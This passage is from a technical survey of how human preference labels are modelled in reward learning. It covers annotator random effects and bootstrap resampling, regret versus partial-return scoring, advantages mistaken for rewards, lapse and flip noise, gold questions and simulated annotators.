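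Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and an audit plan, not evidence that the shift occurs. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they say that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among people who label language-model responses. They propose checking whether preferences drift during a session, or change for many annotators at once when a vendor changes its rules. If preferences were stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Their proposed pilot would test whether certain measures of emotional style in model responses are reliable, but not whether annotators' strain caused that style.

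### Modelling annotators and pairs together

If several annotators judge each pair, the labels are grouped by annotator and by pair at the same time. A model with *crossed random effects* allows for both groupings:

$$\log\frac{P(y_{ia} = 1)}{P(y_{ia} = 0)} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_a$$

Here *y_ia* is annotator *a*'s label on pair *i*, β₀ is the overall preference, and *u_i* and *v_a* are the deviations from it for pair *i* and annotator *a*. The model treats the *u* and *v* values as draws from two normal distributions and estimates the variance of each. The uncertainty in β₀ then reflects the limited numbers of both pairs and annotators.

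The meaning of *v_a* depends on how the analyst codes the labels. It is the annotator's side bias if 1 means that the left-hand trajectory won, and the annotator's liking for the new policy if 1 means that the new policy won. Girard and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model that gives each listener both a side bias and a personal opinion of each speech system.

Leaving out the annotator effect can create false findings about groups of people. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed 13,036 ratings of how offensive online comments were. An earlier analysis had included an effect for each comment but not for each annotator, and had found that annotators' characteristics mattered. When they included both, they found no clear effect of any characteristic on its own, and they suggest that adding the annotator effect may explain the difference. The ratings came from 262 people,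 so the data contain only 262 ages to compare, however many comments each person rated.

### Resampling annotators

A *cluster bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without such a model. To apply it to the 20 annotators:

1. Draw 20 annotators at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the labels of each annotator drawn, repeating them if the annotator appears more than once.
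3. Recalculate the win rate.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

Resampling pairs instead shows how much the result would vary with new pairs but the same annotators. The story study compared three pairings of language models on six questions, which gives 18 preference rates, each based on 140 labels. Resampling only pairs gave 10 intervals that excluded 50%, while resampling annotators gave 5, as did the model with crossed random effects. Annotators varied more than pairs did in 12 of the 18 fits.

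In one comparison, seven annotators gave 140 labels and preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's 60% of the time. Treating the labels as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 68%. When the team resampled only pairs, GPT-5 was ahead in at least 99.9% of resamples. Allowing for variation in both pairs and annotators gives an interval of 43% to 78%, so the study can't show that readers in general prefer GPT-5's stories. The estimated variance between annotators corresponds to an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.1, but this estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only seven people.

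Resampling annotators alone ignores the limited number of pairs. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) resamples annotators and pairs separately. If an annotator is drawn twice and a pair three times, that annotator's label on that pair counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains. The method somewhat overestimates the variance. According to the 2018 paper, McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed effects.

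If vendors differ, we should resample whole vendors for the same reason. But with three vendors, only ten different samples are possible, too few to estimate uncertainty well.

### Choosing who labels what

Better analysis makes the reported uncertainty honest, but reducing it usually takes more annotators. If recruiting and training one annotator costs *c* times as much as one label, the most precise win rate for a fixed budget comes from asking each annotator for about

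$$n = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

labels. If *c* is 25 and ρ is 0.1, this is 15. The budget for 20 annotators with 50 labels each would then pay for 37 annotators with 15 each. They would give only 555 labels, but those would be worth 231 independent ones instead of 169.

The standard error also depends on how the collector assigns pairs to annotators. Suppose the collector wants to compare two new versions of the delivery robot by how often each beats the old one, using 20 annotators with 50 labels each. Some annotators like new versions more than others do, with ρ = 0.1 as before. If ten annotators judge one new version and the other ten judge the other, the standard error of the difference in win rates is 7.7 points. If every annotator judges 25 pairs for each version, an annotator's general liking for new versions raises both win rates equally, so it cancels in the difference and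 the standard error falls to 3.0 points.

Showing each version equally often on each side within each annotator's set removes most of the side bias in the same way. Giving some pairs to several annotators also helps distinguish an annotator who favours one version from one who happened to receive pairs in which that version did well.

Balanced assignment cancels only tastes that affect both versions equally. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three people rate, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. These were ratings rather than preferences between pairs. Every annotator rated every model on every sentence, so differences in strictness cancelled, even though the annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.86 to 4.35. The annotators still disagreed about which models were better. In a standard test that didn't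 account for this disagreement, 19 of the 28 differences between models were significant, but none were when the annotators were treated as a sample from a larger population. Removing one annotator changed the top model in two of three cases.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 annotators, and that with only three annotators, no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be too few, because their calculation assumes that the observed spread in the models' average ratings reflects real differences between the models, when disagreement among the annotators could explain all of it.

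### Two annotators on the same pair

Dependence between two people's labels does no harm if the learner fits each person's reward function separately. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies a learner that maximises one group's reward while keeping another group's above a minimum. Each record contains two responses and one label from each group. In the delivery example, the customer and a neighbour might both judge every pair of runs, perhaps after discussing them.

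Latham and Moharrami fit one reward function to each group's labels and calculate an error bound for each fit. If each bound fails at most 2.5% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%, even if the failures are correlated, so the two labels in a record can depend on each other in any way. The proof still assumes that different records are independent and that each group's labels follow that group's own Bradley-Terry model.

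Fitting the two sets of labels separately avoids an error that pooling them can cause. If the neighbour always copies the customer's answer, the pooled data contain every label twice, and a single fit that treats them all as independent gives standard errors about 30% too small.

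## What do annotators judge: the outcome, the decisions or something else?

Most researchers use the sum of rewards as the score in the logistic formula. A customer who watches the delivery robot may instead judge how well it chose its moves, or how promising its position looks at the end of the clip. If the learner assumes one kind of judgement and annotators make another, it can learn the wrong reward function even if the labels contain no mistakes.

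### Four candidate scores

The simplest score, partial return, depends only on the rewards within the clip. The other three also depend on what could happen next. The *value* of a state, V*(s), is the highest expected return available from that state onwards. In the delivery example, the depot has a value of 4, because run B is the best route and has a return of 4. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and making the best choices afterwards. For a clip of *T* steps from state *s*₀ to state *s_T*, the four quantities are

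$$\begin{aligned}
\text{partial return} &= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t \\
\text{regret} &= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] \\
\text{change in expected return} &= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0) \\
\text{bootstrapped return} &= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T)
\end{aligned}$$

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret as an alternative to partial return. A trajectory's regret is the sum, over its steps, of how far the chosen action falls short of the best one available. In their model, annotators prefer less regret, so the score in the logistic formula is minus the regret. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) proposed the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus V, where V is the annotator's own, possibly wrong, guess of the return that will follow.

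If each action always has the same effect in the same state, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t - V^*(s_T)$$

The negative of the regret then equals the change in expected return. The table gives the scores for the first two moves of runs A and B, assuming the annotator's guesses are accurate.

| Score | Run A | Run B | Probability of preferring B |
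|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −7 | −2 | 0.99 |
| Minus regret, or change in expected return | −3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Bootstrapped return | 1 | 4 | 0.95 |

After two moves, run A is two moves from the door and run B is four moves away. A's shorter remaining distance makes up for some of the damage to the flowers. Each clip's bootstrapped return equals the return of its complete run.

To judge by regret, an annotator must know what ideal behaviour looks like. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a score between partial return and regret that only requires the annotator to predict what the policy in the clip would do next.

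### Complete runs from the same start

Knox and colleagues show that regret and partial return give the same probabilities for two trajectories that start in the same state and end in terminal states, if actions have predictable effects. Nothing more can happen after a terminal state, so its value is 0, and the difference in regret becomes

$$\text{regret}(\tau^0) - \text{regret}(\tau^1) = \big[V^*(s_0^0) - V^*(s_0^1)\big] + \big[R(\tau^1) - R(\tau^0)\big]$$

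where *R* is the return. The first bracket is zero when the starts are the same. Runs A and B have returns of 1 and 4 and regrets of 3 and 0, so the customer prefers B with probability 0.95 under either model. For a dataset of complete deliveries from one depot, the learner therefore doesn't need to know which of the two the customer judges.

The models can make different predictions when the two trajectories start in different places. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and there are no other rewards. One robot starts three moves from the door and takes five to reach it, for a return of −5 and a regret of 2. Another starts eight moves away and takes eight, for a return of −8 and a regret of 0. An annotator who judges by return prefers the five-move run, which started closer, with probability σ(3) = 0.95. One who judges by regret prefers the eight-move run, which wasted no moves, with probability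 σ(2) = 0.88. Bootstrapped return gives the same answer as partial return here, because it doesn't subtract the value of the start.

A run that stops at a time limit hasn't reached a terminal state. If a collector cuts off two software agents after 50 steps, annotators may prefer the one that was closer to finishing, even though neither finished its program.

### Good luck and bad decisions

Regret also differs from the other scores when actions have uncertain effects. Suppose a frozen pond replaces the flower bed. Going around it still gives a return of 4. Crossing gives 6 if the ice holds and −6 if it breaks, with equal probability. The expected return from crossing is 0, so the decision to cross has a regret of 4 whether or not the ice holds.

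Suppose the customer compares a lucky crossing with a trip around the pond. Under partial return, the customer prefers the lucky crossing with probability σ(2) = 0.88, and the change in expected return gives the same figure. Under regret, the customer prefers the safe trip with probability σ(4) = 0.98. Both runs are complete and start at the depot, so chance alone causes the disagreement. The same problem can arise when a software agent skips its tests but happens to produce working code.

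Neither judging the outcome nor judging the decisions is a mistake, and the two provide different information. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their instructions and what they see on screen.

### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues also compare how much the learner could infer from unlimited labels on every pair of clips of a given length. If annotators judge by regret, the fitted reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. Clips that contain only optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof holds even if annotators never err.

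Partial return has no such guarantee, for three reasons. The first is that annotators who never err can give the same labels whether or not a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a safe action gives 0 and a gamble gives either a prize or −10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, but annotators rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last whether the prize is 9 or 11. Random errors would help here, as they did with the size of the flower-bed penalty.

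Labels on clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to the reward at every step. In a task that ends on arrival, this constant can reverse the goal. A robot that gets a reward of -1 for each move should reach the door quickly, but if 2 is added to every step, each move gets +1 and the robot should never arrive. Labels on single steps contain no information about how much the annotator discounts later rewards.

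These results describe ideal annotators. Whether real people judge by regret is a separate question, and an optimal action may be hard to recognise.

### How people compared clips of a delivery van

To find out, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. People could easily spot bad driving in this task, but finding the best route was hard. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The team excluded labels from people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

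The team could test each model without first learning the rewards, because it had taught participants the reward function. It fitted only the scale and measured the average loss on held-out labels. The loss was 0.62 for partial return, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 54%, 57% and 50%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because participants could answer "same" and no model can achieve a loss below 0.69 on those pairs.

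Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more (the rank correlation was at least 0.3). This is good evidence that they considered more than the rewards in the clip. It doesn't establish that they judged decisions, because the correlation could be similar if they paid most attention to where the van ended up.

The team also learned reward functions from the labels and computed the best policy for each. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The partial return model did this well only because the team had collected a second batch of labels to help it. Without that batch, its policies were worse than random driving. According to a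 later description of the method, the batch included pairs in which one clip ended early, which helps to determine the constant per step.

### Changing how annotators judge

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's judgements fit the learner's assumption. They used the same kind of delivery task and tested three methods:

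- They showed people the partial return or regret of each clip, without telling them to use it.
- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it.
- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

They also tested whether training transferred to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the target model, with no allowance for random error.

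| Method | Target | People in target and control groups | Control | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
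| Changing the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |

The control groups' preferences matched regret more often than partial return in every experiment. In the training and question experiments, these groups had seen the van's partial return on screen while learning to drive, which, if it had any effect, should have favoured partial return. The groups are small, but their results support the earlier finding that people's judgements are closer to regret.

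The significance tests treat every label as independent, although each person gave about 50. If labels from the same person had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the standard error of each difference in the training experiment would be about 7 points. The 22-point shift towards partial return would still be clear, but the 7-point shift towards regret and the 10-point effect of changing the question would not. The team also excluded many people for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of the 60 in the question experiment, so the results may not apply to annotators who haven't been screened this way.

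Training people to use regret had no effect on how they labelled the new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because participants had to learn a demanding calculation and then a second task. On scales from 1 to 7, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 and their ability to calculate regret at 4.6. The partial-return group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 1.2 and their ability to calculate partial return at 6.0. Training also had little room to improve agreement with regret, since the control group's labels already agreed with it 73% of the time and training on the original task had raised agreement only to about 75%.

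Labels that fit the assumed model better did not always produce better policies. On the original task, training people to use partial return led to near-optimal driving less often than no training. The team attributes this to the undetermined constant. On the new task, training people to use regret didn't change how well their labels matched regret, but the learned reward functions led to near-optimal driving more often.

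Training can also make people give answers they disagree with. Participants on the original task rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for the regret rule and 4.2 for the partial return rule. A collector who teaches annotators to ignore what happens after the clip may get labels that are easier to model but that reflect the annotators' own preferences less accurately.

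In another experiment, the team added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected return. The labels instead shifted significantly towards regret, so collectors need to test how a question affects labels before relying on it.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Suppose annotators judge by regret, but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. The learner fits a number to each step so that the totals explain the labels. The numbers that fit are *advantages*, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which are 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the learner uses these numbers as rewards.

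If the learner estimates the advantages perfectly, the optimal policies don't change. The best action in every state earns 0 and any other action earns less than 0, so a robot maximises its total by always choosing the best action. Learning a policy may also be faster, because the advantage at each step already includes the action's later consequences.

Suppose the learner's number for each move is its advantage plus an undetermined constant *c*. The robot takes the right route only if *c* is between −1.5 and 1. When the robot drives in a circle without touching the flowers, each move has an advantage of −1. If *c* is 1.5, the robot gains 0.5 on every move of the circle and never delivers the parcel. If *c* is −2, run A scores −3 − 8 = −11 and run B scores 0 − 12 = −12, so the robot tramples the flowers to finish sooner.

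Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds, using labels that a program generated from regret. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that chose the action with the highest number in each state. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the team could predict which agent would do better from the sign of the best available loop's total and whether the optimal policy ended the task.

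Choosing the action with the highest number in each state avoids the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change which action is highest. However, this method is wrong if annotators judged by partial return, since the action with the highest immediate reward may have bad consequences. Another remedy is to extend some clips past the end of the run with steps that earn 0. In the experiments, this moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0.

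Advantages are also specific to the environment in which annotators judged the actions. If someone blocks the path around the flowers, a robot that uses the old advantages will still try to go around, while one that has the true rewards can plan a new route through the flowers.

For chatbots, the advantage interpretation may justify a common shortcut. Developers typically collect preferences between single responses and train the model to maximise the score of each response, without adding up scores over the conversation. The algorithm is the same whether the scores are rewards or advantages, but if they are rewards, it ignores a response's effect on later turns. Advantages already include that effect, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct.

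### Mistaking a means for an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a more serious error, in which annotators judge by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes they judge by partial return and gives each state a fixed reward. If annotators compare single moves from the same state, and these comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward for each state equals its value plus a constant.

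In the delivery example, a learner that rewards the robot for the cell it enters would give 9 for the door, 8 for the cell before it and 7 for the cell before that, each plus the same constant. If the constant is 0, moving back and forth between the two cells before the door earns 15 per round trip, while finishing the delivery earns 9 once. An advantage would prevent this by subtracting the value of the cell the robot leaves, but a reward that depends only on the cell it enters can't do that.

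Marklund and colleagues show that even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. In their example, an agent must pass through a state with reward −1 to reach a goal with a large reward *M*, and then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is *M*/20 and a full cycle takes about 100 steps. Under the learned reward, the agent gets *M*/20 per step by staying in the intermediate state, but only about *M*/100 per step by pursuing the goal. It therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. The example depends on a goal that the agent can't reach often and an intermediate state where it can remain, so the same error may do little harm elsewhere.

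### Separating goals from beliefs

A learner can avoid this error by fitting the reward function and the annotator's guess V together. This also helps when the annotator has false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. This person may prefer a move to the left, away from the treasure. A learner that assumes the person understands the grid and judges by regret will conclude that something on the left is rewarding. With a bootstrapped model, the learner can attribute the preference to V and still recover the right goal.

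The guarantee behind this model holds only if annotators compare clips by imagining how each one will continue, always using the same policy and the same beliefs about the environment. The table assumes that the learner knows how the environment really works, and shows whether unlimited labels would then lead to a reward function that matches the annotator's goals.

| What the annotator judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
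|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this comparison, but it requires the learner to estimate more from the same labels. In a simulation on a grid of 25 cells, Marklund and Van Roy needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner recovered the same goal whether the simulated annotators' beliefs were correct or false. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels. Complete deliveries have the same advantage, since they all end at the door.

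### Judgements that are not sums

All four scores add up the rewards in a clip or the shortfalls of its actions. Bewley and Lecue point out that summing step features assumes people assess every step separately and then add up their assessments accurately. A customer might instead forgive one trip through the flowers but not a second, or remember only the worst moment.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, use a more flexible score:

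$$\text{score}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(\tau)\; \hat r\big(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t\big)$$

The reward at each step can depend on everything that has happened so far, so a second trip through the flowers can receive a lower reward than the first. The weight *w_t* depends on the whole clip, so one event can count for more than many ordinary steps. If every weight is 1 and the reward depends only on the current state and action, the score is the partial return.

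The team built this model as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and fitted it to human labels. They compared it with a standard reward model and with an older type of network that also uses information from earlier steps. The table shows the average performance of the resulting policies, measured by success rate for the robot arm and by normalised score for the other tasks.

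| Tasks | Standard reward | Older network with memory | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gains are large in the maze and small for the robot arm. They show that the new model is useful, but not that people weigh moments as it does, since a better network could improve the results for other reasons. The older network could also represent history, yet it did worse than the standard reward on the robot arm. Kim and colleagues use the weights only to predict preferences. They train the policy on the history-dependent rewards without the weights, so it does not maximise the weighted score used to predict the labels.

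Bewley and Lecue designed their video display with a more specific hypothesis in mind, that the most intense moment and the end matter most. Psychologists call this the *peak-end rule*. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on people labelling their own emotions, cites a study in which this bias strongly influenced labels given afterwards. Kim and colleagues use similar research to justify their weights. This evidence about trajectories is indirect, because none of these experiments measured how much the peak or the end influences preferences between long runs of an agent.

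The effect could be large if it occurs. Suppose the customer scores a delivery by averaging the rewards of its worst move and its last move. The last move of every delivery has a reward of 9, including the bonus. Run A, whose worst move has a reward of −6, scores 1.5, and run B, whose worst move has a reward of −1, scores 4. The customer still prefers B. But run C, which avoids the flowers and takes eight moves, also scores 4, so the customer is indifferent between B and C even though their returns differ by 2. A run that goes through the flowers three times scores the same as one that goes through them once.

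A collector could test whether annotators give more weight to the end of a run by showing them pairs of long runs with the same mistake at different points. If the mistake lowers the return by the same amount wherever it occurs and the runs are otherwise equivalent, a consistent preference for the run with the earlier mistake would suggest that they do.

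## How are error, indifference and unreliable answers modelled?

An annotator who knows what to look for in a delivery may still click the wrong button, look away and miss something important, or have no preference between the two trajectories. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for some of these cases but not others. This section assumes one annotator, or several who share one reward function, so differences in values don't explain any of the labels.

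### Mistakes on easy pairs

The usual measure of reliability is the inverse temperature β, which multiplies the difference in return, Δ. A customer with β = 1 prefers run B to run A 95% of the time, and one with β = 1/3 does so 73% of the time. But under this model, even the second customer hardly ever gets an easy pair wrong, meaning one where Δ is large.

People make slips on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, however different the clips are. If ε is this *lapse rate*, the probability of preferring the better trajectory becomes

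$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With ε = 0.1, the probability can't rise above 95%, so the model always allows at least a 5% chance of a wrong answer.

The lapse term matters most when a label is wrong and the predicted difference is large. At a difference of 8, one wrong label adds about 8 to the loss without the lapse term and about 3 with it. The size of the gradient with respect to the estimated difference falls even more, from 1.0 to 0.006, so one slip no longer outweighs many careful answers. But the lapse term also makes the model's own mistakes harder to correct. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, the lapse term explains a correct label as a probable slip, so the label barely changes the model.

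Leaving out the lapse term distorts the learned rewards, for example when an annotator answers at random 10% of the time and the learner fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to unlimited labels on each pair.

| True difference | Better trajectory wins | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 91% | 2.28 |
| 8 | 95% | 2.94 |

The largest difference shrinks the most, so multiplying all the estimates by a constant can't correct them. Including the lapse term removes this bias but can't restore the lost information. Differences of 8 and 80 both produce a 95% win rate, so the labels hardly distinguish them.

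Some researchers instead model *label flips*, in which the annotator forms a preference and then records the opposite with a fixed probability. A 10% flip rate produces the same distribution of labels as a 20% lapse rate, because half of all random answers match the annotator's preference by chance. Readers comparing noise levels across papers therefore need to check which rate each paper reports. Flip rates above 50% have no equivalent lapse rate. They describe an annotator who has misread the instructions and whose labels become useful once the collector reverses them.

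### A preference for one side of the screen

An annotator who leans towards the left-hand video can be modelled by adding a constant *b*:

$$P(\text{left preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta_{\text{left}} + b)$$

where Δ_left is the return of the left-hand trajectory minus that of the right-hand one. If *b* is 0.5 and one trajectory is better by 1, the annotator prefers it 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. The log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5. Their average recovers the true difference of 1, and half the gap between them recovers *b*.

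Under this formula, side bias affects close pairs much more than clear ones, but clicking on the left without watching affects clear pairs too. If an annotator does this in 10% of comparisons, a much worse trajectory wins about 10% of the time when it is on the left and almost never when it is on the right. The lapse model can represent this by replacing the coin toss with a fixed choice of side.

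### Indifference is not error

When two trajectories are equally good, a random answer is not a mistake. Careful and careless annotators give similar answers on such pairs, so the lapse rate can be estimated only from pairs where one trajectory is clearly better.

Repeating questions doesn't by itself distinguish lapses from errors caused by small differences between trajectories. In the robot-arm test by Lyu and colleagues, people with plain side-by-side videos gave the same answer to 79% of repeated pairs. If all the pairs were equally hard and the two answers independent, people would have chosen the more popular trajectory 88% of the time. Either a difference of 2 with no lapses or very large differences with a lapse rate of 24% would produce that figure.

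Tie and skip buttons let annotators report indifference directly. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, gives its simulated annotators a threshold for each. They declare a tie if the two trajectories' returns differ by less than the first threshold, and skip the pair if both returns are below the second. (How the learner codes ties is a separate choice.) Because this skip rule depends on the trajectories and not on which one is preferred, it doesn't bias the remaining labels. But it removes comparisons between two bad trajectories, which a learner may need early in training, when most of the agent's trajectories are bad.

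### When labels reveal reliability

One annotator's inverse temperature, β, can't be separated from the scale of the rewards, but the β values of two annotators who share a reward function can be compared. Suppose the customer prefers B to A 95% of the time and a neighbour with the same reward function does so 73% of the time. Their log-odds are about 3 and 1, so the neighbour's β is about a third of the customer's.

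The ratio determines how the learner should weight the labels. For close pairs, the information a label gives about the difference in return is proportional to β², so one label from the customer gives about as much information as nine from the neighbour. A learner that gives both people the same β and an equal number of labels would estimate the difference between A and B as 1.7, which describes neither person.

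The neighbour's 73% could also come from a lapse rate of 49% with β = 1. At a difference in return of 8, however, a neighbour with β = 1/3 would choose the better trajectory 94% of the time, and one with the high lapse rate only 76% of the time. Distinguishing the two explanations therefore requires pairs of varying difficulty.

### Gold questions

A *gold question* is a pair whose answer the collector already knows, mixed in with the ordinary pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study how to use such questions to decide which annotators get a bonus. In their theory, which covers both the lapse model and the inverse-temperature model, the collector estimates an annotator's commitment from the gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate passes a test.

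Adding gold questions reduces the effect of luck on this test, but more slowly than it would if annotators' effort were fixed, because annotators who expect to pass can reduce their effort until they are close to the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 reduces the variance by a factor of about 2.3.

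They recommend gold questions that have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the task. To find candidates, they use a reward model and keep the pairs on which its predicted probability is furthest from one half. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's prediction matched the recorded human label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Even a few per cent of mismatches matters, because an annotator with a 10% lapse rate would miss only 5% of gold questions whose given answer is correct. They suggest having experts check the candidates.

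An experiment with 90 paid annotators compared realistic gold questions with more obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. It split the annotators by whether they had answered every check correctly, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the ordinary pairs. The accuracy gap was larger with the realistic gold questions, which suggests that they identified careful annotators better.

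Many careless annotators can pass a short test. An annotator with a 10% lapse rate has a 36% chance of answering 20 gold questions without a mistake, and an 8% chance with 50. Easy questions also give little information about β. An annotator with β = 1/3 answers correctly 99.3% of the time when the difference is 15, but may still be a poor judge of close pairs.

### Annotators who misunderstand what is valuable

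An annotator can answer carefully and still be wrong about what matters. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe a rater's *competence* with two parameters. The inverse temperature β measures how deliberately the rater chooses, and λ measures how well the rater knows the true reward weights θ. The rater judges by a personal version of the weights,

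$$\vartheta \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\theta,\; \frac{I}{\lambda^2}\right), \qquad P(\tau^0 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,\langle \phi(\tau^0)-\phi(\tau^1),\,\vartheta\rangle\big)$$

where φ gives the features of a trajectory. As λ grows, the rater's weights approach the true ones.

In the delivery example, the true weights are −1 for a move and −5 for entering the flower bed. If λ is 1, each of the rater's weights is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. B takes two more moves than A but avoids the flowers, so B's perceived advantage over A has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.2. About 9% of such raters would believe A is better.

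More labels from the same person can average out the errors that β describes, because each answer brings a new one. The errors that λ describes remain, because the rater draws the wrong weights once and uses them in every answer. For the same reason, Agnihotri and colleagues say that λ can hardly be estimated from one rater. They propose estimating β by maximum likelihood or from how evenly the data spread over actions, although the second method needs a constant set by hand.

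Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, starts from an offline dataset of comparisons and then collects more. In each round it:

1. draws two plausible guesses about the rewards and the environment from its current beliefs;
2. works out the best policy for each guess and runs each policy once;
3. asks the rater which trajectory is better and updates its beliefs.

The main theorem bounds how far the final policy falls short of the best one. With *S* states, *A* actions, *H* steps and *K* rounds, the bound is proportional to *S*√(*AH*³/*K*), ignoring logarithms, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. The bound also shrinks exponentially as the offline dataset grows, and faster for a more competent rater. But the formula has no term for the dataset's coverage, so the exponential rate can't hold for every dataset.

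In two small simulated tasks, a higher β, a higher λ and more offline labels all led to better policies. With the wrong β or λ, the algorithm did worse but still beat two earlier methods. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) reports the same pattern for single choices instead of sequences. The method can also handle several raters by giving each their own β and λ. A program produced the ratings in the tests of wrong parameters, so the results don't show whether two parameters are enough to describe a person.

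### How well simulated annotators stand in for people

Many experiments use a program that labels pairs according to the task's own reward, because it is fast and its errors are known. Lee and colleagues compared a program that never errs with five that each have one flaw:

- it draws labels from the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1;
- it flips 10% of its labels;
- it skips pairs in which both segments are poor;
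- it declares ties between similar segments;
- it gives more weight to recent steps, with each step counting 10% less than the one after it.

With the last flaw, the first step of a 50-step segment has about 0.6% of the weight of the last.

The two algorithms tested with these simulated annotators did fairly well with perfect labels, ties and skips, but often badly with flipped or random labels. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, labels with ties or skips produced better policies than perfect labels did. Later papers, including *RIME* (2024), which studies learning from noisy preferences, reused the simulated annotators. The simulations introduce errors independently for each pair, whereas fatigue and side bias can affect many of a person's labels at once. An algorithm that does well in these tests may therefore still fail with people.

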